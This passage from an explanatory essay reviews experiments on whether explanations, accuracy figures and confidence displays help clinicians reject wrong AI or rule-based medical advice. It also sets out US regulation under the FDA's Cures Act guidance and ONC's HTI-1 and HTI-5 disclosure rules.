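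One group saw only the advice. Another also saw an if-then explanation, which gave the deciding factor and the value at which the advice would have changed, such as a temperature above 30 degrees. The third group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right.

In the first experiment, the system was always right, and 45 people tried to learn how it worked. After 18 practice cases, they saw 30 new situations and predicted the system's advice and named the factor that would decide it. People who had seen if-then explanations were better at naming the factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. People without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The if-then group also felt they understood the system better, but across participants, perceived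 understanding did not correlate with performance.

The second experiment, with 45 different people, used a faulty system with some wrong thresholds. For example, people needed a higher dose when the temperature was above 26 degrees, but the system's rule began at 31, so it would miss a 28-degree day. An if-then explanation includes the threshold, so the wrong value was visible in it. Participants could also work out the right thresholds, because they learned after each of 18 practice cases whether their decision had been correct. The system was wrong in six of the practice cases and in a third of all cases.

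People who saw if-then explanations followed the advice more often than people who saw none, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues did not count right and wrong advice separately when they measured how often people followed it, but the two results allow a rough estimate. There were only two doses to choose from, so anyone who rejected wrong advice chose the correct dose. If a group follows the advice in two more of 30 cases and its score stays the same, one of the extra cases must have been right advice and the other wrong. Only ten of the 30 pieces of advice were wrong, so the group would follow right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. Scores in the experiment were slightly higher with explanations, so the extra advice people followed may have been right slightly more often than in this example.

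The finding is also fragile. The difference between the if-then group and the group without explanations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The analysis excluded one person in the if-then group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion changed the result. The effect of the past examples was clearer.

A physician knows more about insulin than these volunteers did and might recognise a wrong threshold without any practice. But several volunteers said the explanations lacked a causal reason, which was also Clancey's complaint about MYCIN's rules. A physician reading a rule in an unfamiliar specialty could be in much the same position as the volunteers.

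### How much weight physicians give to explained advice

Almost all the experiments with physicians come from machine learning, where explanations usually list the factors that influenced the output and contain no rules. Two of these experiments measured how much explanations change physicians' reliance on advice, but had no known right answer to judge the advice by.

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 physicians in Vienna four hours to review the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival, saw a computer's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured the weight physicians gave the advice by how far they moved towards the computer's estimate. For example, a physician who moved from 60% to 50% after seeing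 an estimate of 30% went a third of the way, giving the advice a weight of 0.33, which was also the median in the study. The physicians believed they were using two AI systems, only one of which gave explanations, but both displayed the same predetermined estimates. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanation was a chart of influential factors, some of them fictional, with randomly generated values. A physician who read it critically should have trusted the advice less. Some did question the chart, which may be why participants gave the explained advice no extra weight. But at least seven months later, the researchers asked participants how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with the chart and 4 to the one without.

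In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. An AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose unaided, and a suggestion with a list of the most important factors shifted it by 85 ml an hour. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained suggestions. Experts do not agree on the right doses in sepsis, so it is unclear whether either shift was an improvement.

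Studies like these could miss a small benefit, but the gain from adding an explanation can also be small when researchers know the right answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

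A rule trace could help clinicians catch wrong advice better than these displays do. It can't contain random values, since the program prints the rules it ran, and a condition such as "the organism is a rod" is easier to dispute than the length of a bar. But Laxar's result suggests that readers may not examine the trace closely. Participants spent around three minutes on each patient, and a physician with that little time might well take a rule trace, like a chart, as a sign that the advice has reasons behind it.

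### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Wrong advice can lead clinicians away from the right answer even when it comes without reasons. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. In one set of predictions from a machine-learning model, about nine in ten were wrong. For the conditions these predictions covered, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the predictions.

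Three experiments on clinicians included known errors and varied the explanation: *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Participants and task | Explanation | Share of advice wrong | Result when the advice was wrong |
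|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wysocki and colleagues | 23 health professionals; whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 | Charts of the factors behind the score and of earlier patients | 2 of 10 cases | 65% followed it without the explanation, 48% with it |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students; chest X-rays | Text in the style of a radiology report | 30% | Accuracy with text was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map and 7.3 lower than with both |
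| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 US radiologists; diagnosis from scans | Step-by-step reasoning by a language model | 4 of 20 cases | 30.4% followed it with the reasoning, 30.6% with little or no explanation |

Explanations seem to have helped in one experiment, hurt in another and made no difference in the third. The details of the experiments account for some of the disagreement.

Wysocki and colleagues' tool scores only the severity of a patient's COVID-19. In both planted errors, it recommended sending home a patient who needed to be in hospital because of recent chemotherapy. A rule-based system could easily make the same mistake with a patient outside its scope. The chart gave clinicians a chance to catch the error, because the factors it listed behind the score covered only COVID-19. A physician using XPLAIN could similarly notice that nothing on the screen mentioned a recent heart attack.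 However, 11 of the 23 professionals followed the explained error, compared with 15 who followed the unexplained one. This difference is small, and the explanation may not have caused it. The two errors concerned different patients, and everyone saw the unexplained one first, so the second patient may have been easier or the participants more alert. More than half said the explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and 17% said they now understood it less.

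Kayser's experiment is larger and more relevant to rules. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each kind of explanation and 20 with none, and three experienced radiologists rated each explanation for factual correctness. An explanation can be largely correct even if the conclusion is wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. When wrong advice came with a largely correct text explanation, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

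A rule-based system will often put its users in this position, as Rule 037 does when the patient has *Pseudomonas*. Although the text in Kayser's experiment came from a neural network and did not record its reasoning, a reader who checks each statement and finds them all correct has the same reason to agree with either system.

Text explanations also made participants more willing to accept right advice that came with a poor explanation, and in those cases their accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps. Across all cases, the gains and losses cancelled out. Participants given text seem to have agreed with the advice more often in general, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Showing a heat map beside the text reduced the harm, perhaps because participants could then compare the words with a particular part of the image.

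The most recent of the three experiments has the most experienced participants, with an average of 13.6 years of practice, and the most encouraging headline result. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, an older language model, were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without it, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

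Radiologists followed wrong advice equally often with and without the reasoning, which gives that conclusion little support. Part of the gain came from better advice, since asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain output, and the reasoning had no significant effect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning, so it may have helped, probably by persuading them to accept right diagnoses.

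A different group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Physicians are used to this format, which should remind them to consider alternatives. When the top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, 80% still gave that diagnosis. The model erred on different cases in different formats, so the errors in some formats may have been more tempting than in others.

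Poor explanations can also undermine correct advice. In one of Kayser's cases, the AI correctly said that the patient had inhaled material into the lungs, but it explained this poorly, and participants did worse than they did without explanations. Poor explanations may also affect later decisions made without the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Those who got right answers with wrong explanations did worse when they later classified buildings by themselves. The participants weren't experts and had little knowledge with which to question the explanations, but a junior doctor learning from a decision-support system may not have much more.

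### What the reviews add

Reviews of this research give a more favourable picture, partly because of what the studies measured. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with how a system communicates uncertainty. Of the 53, 38 reported that explanations made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or overreliance, with some studies in both groups. Among the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked people how much they trusted the system, and only six checked whether that trust matched how often the system was right.

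Strong and colleagues mention one experiment in which researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and explanations improved clinicians' performance. Performance meant agreeing with right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so the improvement could have come from either. They also cite the experiment as an example of overreliance. Nagendran and colleagues describe a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.

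*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies of AI-generated explanations. It included only studies with a working AI model and computer-generated explanations, and excluded those whose participants had no relevant knowledge. These criteria are sensible for a review meant to guide developers, but they leave out some of the experiments that bear most directly on whether people notice bad advice or empty reasons. Researchers who want full control over the errors often simulate the system, and the reviewers dropped 19 studies at the last stage because they did this. The criteria would exclude van der Waa's invented insulin adviser and Laxar's random charts.

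### Experience, time and the effort of checking

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the clearest figures, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

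| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions the three groups were almost equal. A hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that experience made no difference.

Students showed a similar weakness in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025). Participants first read an image unaided, then saw an AI's verdict and a heat map. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall and 13.0 among students, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students.

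These experiments suggest that MYCIN's intended users, who were not specialists, would be among those most likely to accept its mistakes. They would also gain the most from its correct advice, so whether the program would help them overall depends on how often it is right, which they don't know.

Clinicians also tend to spend more time on explanations when they already disagree with the system. In Wysocki's experiment, professionals who followed the tool's advice took a median of 48 seconds per case without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. Those who went against it took 61 seconds without an explanation and 84 with one, although the second difference could be due to chance. The explained cases always came last, so practice may account for some of the speed. The pattern still resembles that of the HIV clinician who would open an explanation only if the system's estimate differed from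 her own, and it suggests that clinicians spend the least time on explanations when they share the system's error.

Explanations added only a few seconds in the other experiments too. Kayser's participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with a text explanation. Nagendran's doctors took 79 seconds with the AI's suggestion alone and 83 with the explanation. In four extra seconds, a doctor can glance at a list of factors but can hardly compare it with the patient's record.

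*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are also more likely to defer to a computer when its output is harder to check independently. They should defer less when the output is easier to check. Spitzer and Holstein's survey of earlier work includes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance. The proposed reason is that the explanations made the advice easier to verify, which agrees with Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

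Clinicians' comments on hospital alerts give some evidence from rules in real use. Those who typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!" caught a wrong rule because they only needed to know how their patient took the drug. But nobody counted the clinicians who ordered the unnecessary blood test, so we can't tell from the comments what share of the wrong alerts clinicians caught.

Rules therefore have an advantage when the advice depends on one condition that the clinician can look up. MYCIN's longer chains of rules lose much of that advantage. To check a single inferred condition, the physician had to ask HOW and read another rule, even though the recommendation already seemed reasonable. With three minutes per patient, she would have time for few such checks.

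### From following advice to estimating accuracy

The share of a system's advice that a clinician finds acceptable can be a poor estimate of how often the system is right. An experiment published in October 2026 shows this, although it did not compare different explanations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model for each case. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 568 of the 680 right recommendations (84%) and 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%).

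They therefore accepted 942 of 1,428 recommendations, or 66%, from a system that was right only 48% of the time, so the acceptance rate overstated its accuracy by 18 points. Their judgement still had some value, because 60% of the advice they accepted was right, compared with 48% of all the advice. But they accepted half of the wrong advice, even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct and lost points for each mistake. They did so despite rating their trust in wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale. The participants were mostly nurses, whose work doesn't usually include making these diagnoses, so physicians might have rejected more.

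Physicians also don't necessarily correct a mistaken impression when they see how patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although recovery did not differ between these patients and the others. The same happened in a second experiment, where the treatment did not work for anyone. Physicians may therefore see evidence of a system's errors and still not use it unless someone counts the results.

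Explanations can change how accurate a system seems even when its accuracy stays the same. Kayser's participants believed they were using four different AI models. All four gave the right advice 70% of the time, but participants judged the one with heat maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text. They preferred the text, which also led them to accept more errors.

Some clinicians prefer to consider accuracy first and explanations second. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia and showed them conflicting explanations for the same warning about a patient. In one example, only one of the explanations gave the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as its main factor. The conflict didn't trouble the clinicians much as long as the warning was accurate. Every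 warning in the exercise was accurate, so the interviews can't show whether a conflict would have alerted them to a false one.

Van der Waa and colleagues asked participants directly how accurate the system was. The average estimate was 75% in both experiments, although the system was always right in the first and right two-thirds of the time in the second. Estimates ranged from 30% to 90% in the first experiment, where participants got no feedback, and from 50% to 95% in the second, where they had learned the results of 18 practice cases. The two experiments used different people, and the averages combine those who saw if-then explanations with those who saw past examples or no explanation, so they don't isolate the effect of the if-then rules.

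None of these experiments asked clinicians to estimate a system's accuracy from rule explanations alone. Researchers could test this with several rule-based programs whose success rates are known and very different. They would show physicians each program's rule traces from a series of cases, without the outcomes, and ask how often the program is right. If physicians gave higher estimates to the better programs and came reasonably close to the true rates, that would directly support Buchanan and Shortliffe's hope.

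## What accuracy figures add, and what US rules ask vendors to disclose

A hospital that knows how often a program is right can print that figure beside the program's advice, so physicians don't have to guess it from the rules. Few experiments have directly compared whether physicians make better decisions with accuracy figures or with explanations.

### Figures and reasons in a test on strep throat

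Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, made the comparison with 121 US clinicians who see patients remotely. Forty-eight were physicians, and the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each clinician used a short description and a smartphone photograph to decide whether each of eight patients with sore throats had strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics.

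For the first four patients, the clinicians had the Modified Centor Score, a simple rule-based aid. It adds points for age, fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough, and turns the total into a likelihood of strep. For the other four, they saw a verdict of "positive" or "negative" from a mock-up of an AI system, with one of three kinds of support:

- Performance figures: the system's sensitivity (the share of infected patients it detects), its specificity (the share of uninfected patients it clears) and its predictive values (how often its positive and negative verdicts are right), beside the same figures for a rapid strep test.
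- Feature contributions: bars showing how far redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry tongue" had each pushed the verdict.
- Examples: two similar patients with the same verdict and two patients with the opposite one.

| Support | Infected patients identified | Uninfected patients cleared | Agreement with the advice | Uninfected patients sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% | 30% |
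| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 60% | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| AI with examples | 62% | 90% | 76% | 40% |

All the advice was right, so the agreement column also gives each group's accuracy. Clinicians were right far more often with the AI than with the score, but the comparison is biased against the score. For infected patients, the score showed a likelihood of between 11% and 17%, while the AI showed "positive". A clinician who read "17%" and answered "no strep" had understood the number, but Gomez and colleagues counted the answer as disagreement and as an error. Anyone who took every likelihood at face value would have called all four patients negative and been right 50% of the time, which is better than the clinicians did. The clinicians also always used the score before the AI, and on different patients.

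The fairer comparison is among the three AI groups. Clinicians who saw examples agreed with the AI significantly more often than those who saw feature contributions. Those who saw performance figures fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. No group saw the AI's verdict alone, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three kinds of support was better than none.

The study also can't show whether accuracy figures help clinicians reject wrong advice, because the AI's advice was always correct and every override was therefore a mistake.

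### How clinicians read the figures

Clinicians reported less trust in the AI with performance figures than in the Centor score, rating them 4.65 and 4.95 on a seven-point scale. They also rated their understanding of the AI's advice lower, at 4.68 compared with 5.20 for the score. Gomez and colleagues suggest that clinicians trusted the score because they knew it well and because bodies such as the American College of Physicians endorse it. Yet the same clinicians followed the AI more often than the score, so their trust ratings were a poor guide to which advice they followed.

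They also sent more uninfected patients for a confirmatory test when they saw performance figures than when they used the score. Clinicians who saw feature contributions and no error rates ordered even more tests, so the extra testing may not reflect sensible caution after a reminder that the system makes mistakes. The differences among the AI groups could also be due to chance. Gomez and colleagues invented the performance figures, choosing values that earlier interviews suggested clinicians would find acceptable, so it is unknown how the participants would have reacted to bad ones.

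The figures were the same for every patient. A physician could use an overall figure like this to judge whether she is using the hypothetical Program A or the less reliable Program B, which she couldn't do from a single explanation that looked sound. Physicians who use such figures well should agree more with good systems and less with bad ones, but there is no reason to expect them to get better at spotting individual errors.

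Predictive values also change between places where the program works equally well, for the same reason that the prostate test meant less in a young man than in an old one. Suppose a program detects 90% of strep infections and correctly clears 90% of uninfected patients. At a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients have strep, a positive result is right 79% of the time (270 of 340). At a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 have it, a positive result is right 32% of the time (45 of 140). A physician at the second clinic who relied on the first clinic's 79% would overtreat many patients.

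The strep experiment has a version of this problem. Each clinician judged four patients with the score, and two of the four were infected, although the highest likelihood on the screen was 17%. Gomez and colleagues had deliberately picked equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, so the mismatch didn't come from an error in the score. But the clinicians had no way to see that the likelihoods came from a different mix of patients.

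A hospital can recalculate a predictive value if it knows how common the disease is among its own patients. Failures like the Mount Sinai X-ray model's at new hospitals are harder to correct. If a program has learned the wrong thing, recalculating won't fix it, and the hospital has to test the program again.

### An accuracy figure that was too high

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) did include wrong advice. Its 288 participants were members of the public, not clinicians, and decided whether to approve eight loan applications. One group worked without AI. The other five saw an AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its 83% accuracy on test data. Four of these five also saw an explanation: similar applications, feature contributions, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals (changes to the application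 that would have reversed the prediction).

Everyone who saw the AI saw the same 83% accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show what such a figure adds. It does show what people do when the figure is too high for the cases in front of them. Cau and Spano chose eight loans of which the AI got only five right (62.5%), and didn't tell the participants. The AI had the same accuracy on eight earlier practice loans, and participants learned the right answer after each one.

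| AI's advice | Confidence shown | Number of loans | How often participants followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

Averaged over the loans, participants followed wrong advice 77% of the time and right advice 69% of the time. They made the correct decision on 52% of the loans, and would have done better by accepting everything the AI recommended. With only eight loans, a few misleading applications could account for much of these results. Still, neither the accuracy figure nor the practice nor the explanations stopped participants from accepting most of the AI's mistakes.

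High confidence raised agreement from 61% to 84%. Unlike the accuracy figure, confidence varies from case to case, so it could help people find the errors. But it was misleading in this study, because two of the four high-confidence predictions were wrong and only one of the four low-confidence ones was. Cau and Spano created this mismatch deliberately, and they recommend that developers check whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right before showing that confidence to users.

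None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy in the planned analysis. Each if-then rule came with a precision figure, which the software was set to keep at 95% or more. Precision measures how reliably the rule predicts *the AI's output*, including when that output is wrong. A participant could easily have mistaken it for the chance that the advice was right, much as a physician might misread a MYCIN certainty factor. Twelve participants found the rules useful and easy to follow, but twelve others found them hard to understand, and some wanted the reasoning behind them, which Clancey had also found lacking in MYCIN's rules.

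Only counterfactuals showed any sign of doing better. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw them made more accurate decisions, which is consistent with their rejecting more of the wrong advice. But Cau and Spano found no significant differences when they compared the conditions in pairs, and participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature contributions.

Cau and Spano also review earlier experiments that varied the stated accuracy, again mostly with members of the public. Yin and colleagues found that people predicting the outcomes of speed dates followed a model more often when they were shown a higher accuracy figure, though the effect depended on how well they saw the model perform. Kahr and colleagues also found that people preferred the more accurate system when estimating jail sentences. For loan decisions, He and colleagues found no significant effect.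 Lai and Tan came closest to comparing accuracy figures with explanations, in a task that involved spotting deception. People who saw the AI's prediction with an explanation were about as accurate as those who were told that the AI performed well.

Lai and Tan's result fits the strep experiment. Accuracy figures and reasons both seem to make people more willing to take a system's advice. That is useful if the system is good, and the one in the strep experiment was perfect. But neither that experiment nor the loan experiment gives solid evidence that an accuracy figure makes people better at rejecting wrong advice.

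### The Cures Act and the right to review the basis

US law has had to take a position on what clinicians can judge for themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from that definition. The exclusion has four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. In plain words:

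1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitors such as electrocardiographs.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when treating an individual patient.

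Software that meets all four conditions, including that clinicians can check the reasons for its advice, falls outside FDA's rules for devices. FDA therefore doesn't check how well that software performs.

The fourth condition is closer to Buchanan and Shortliffe's view than to the other two, because it treats a clinician who can see the reasons as a sufficient safeguard. But it requires less of the clinician than they did. Congress wrote about decisions for an individual patient, which concern whether the software is correct in that case, and the condition doesn't require anyone to work out how often the software is right.

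### What FDA wants clinicians to see

FDA has to decide what counts as "the basis" for a recommendation. It revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth condition in other ways, but it shows what FDA expects the software or its labelling to include:

- **Purpose:** the intended use, users and patients.
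- **Inputs:** the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be.
- **Logic:** a plain-language summary of the method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or a review of clinical studies.
- **Data:** a description of the data behind the recommendations, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients.
- **Validation:** the results of clinical studies that tested the recommendations, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely.
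- **The patient:** relevant facts about the case, and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the inputs.

MYCIN's explanations would cover some of this list well. FDA says clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, and a HOW answer shows much the same thing. FDA also wants developers to identify their sources, such as published studies and dated guidelines, which would partly supply the medical reasons that Clancey found missing. The validation item reflects the view that only results can show reliability. By including it, FDA has interpreted a test about reviewing reasons as also covering performance.

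FDA recommends that developers describe their validation results but names no minimum success rate or number of cases. MYCIN's developers could have followed this recommendation by describing their study of ten meningitis patients, but a physician would have had to know how little ten cases can show. Developers can also put the results in the labelling, which a busy physician may never read.

FDA also worries that clinicians won't have time to check. Its guidance describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and notes that urgency makes it worse. FDA therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, however good its explanations are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the 2022 version placed this limit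 under the third condition. The move makes sense, because nobody has time to review the basis for the advice when a decision is urgent. But FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes "time-critical".

This would matter for a program like MYCIN. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules. MYCIN gave this kind of advice, but its designers built it for patients too sick to wait a day or two for laboratory results, and a physician choosing drugs for meningitis may have very little time to type WHY. FDA's policy of not enforcing the rules could easily either cover a modern MYCIN or exclude it.

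Most ordinary alerts are unregulated if they meet all four conditions. FDA's examples include warnings about drug allergies, notices of duplicate tests and reminders about preventive care. The lead-test reminder that stopped working at Brigham and Women's Hospital was of the last kind. FDA recognises in its guidance that people may fail to act because a computer didn't prompt them, but a clinician can't review the basis for a recommendation that never appeared.

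### Two lists in the certification rule

Another US rule came closer to requiring performance information. ONC, the federal health-technology office, certifies electronic health record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In late 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified systems to disclose "source attributes", or standard facts about the decision support they supply. The rule has separate lists of attributes for two kinds of decision support.

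Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes ONC's definition of a predictive intervention as one based on algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". MYCIN's rules came from experts, so they would belong to the other category, evidence-based interventions. The classification depends on where a rule came from, so an if-then rule that software extracted from patient records would be predictive even if an expert had written an identical one.

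According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, the attributes developers must disclose for evidence-based rules include a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release and revision dates. Developers must also disclose whether a rule uses certain demographic data, data on patients' social circumstances, or health assessments. Users must be able to reach this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

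This list is closest to Clancey's view. A citation attached to MYCIN's Rule 543 could have led a physician to research on infections in patients taking steroids, where she could have found the rule's rationale, which MYCIN never stored. Knowing who funded that research might help her decide whether to read it sceptically. But none of these attributes measures how often the rule is right. The citation for the amiodarone alert, for example, would have stayed accurate while the alert was missing new patients.

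Vendors must disclose much more about predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 attributes, which describe how developers built, validated and maintained each tool. They include the tool's output, intended use and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Mintz adds that developers must give users enough technical performance information to judge whether a tool is valid, effective and safe. The list reflects the view that reliability should be judged by results, but the clinician or hospital still has to interpret them.

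The difference between the lists is understandable, because people can read a rule and look up its source, but they often can't read a model that learned from data. Still, the list for rules requires too little disclosure. MYCIN's developers could read every one of their rules and still needed experiments to find out how good its advice was. In 2025, a physician using a certified record system could in principle find performance information for a sepsis predictor, but HTI-1's list didn't entitle her to the same information about a hand-written sepsis rule.

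### The withdrawal of the disclosure lists

ONC has now decided to drop both lists. It proposed this in December 2025 as part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5, and published the final version on 28 October 2026. After public comment, ONC removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, not the 34 it had proposed. But the final rule eliminates all source attributes, for evidence-based and predictive tools alike, as The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. It also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the HTI-1 requirements are still formally in place in early December.

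According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC's reason was that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

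Low use of the disclosures is a weakness in a policy that leaves clinicians to judge software from published facts, and it fits the experiments, in which clinicians spent little time on explanations. But the reports of low use came from developers, who had to bear the cost of the disclosures. Also, not every clinician needs to read a figure for overall accuracy, because someone at the hospital can read it once, before buying the software or switching it on, and decide for everyone who will see the advice.

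Hospitals seem to have wanted the information for a similar purpose. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures for predictive tools to a nutrition label. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that, without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI tools themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but hasn't committed to new disclosure requirements.

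From 28 December, a hospital that wants performance figures for the decision support in its record system will mostly have to ask for them in its contract, unless FDA regulates the software as a device. ONC kept one older requirement, that certified systems support user feedback on evidence-based rules. This feedback is useful, as comments like "cyclosporine is eye drops!" show, but users seldom comment on silent failures.
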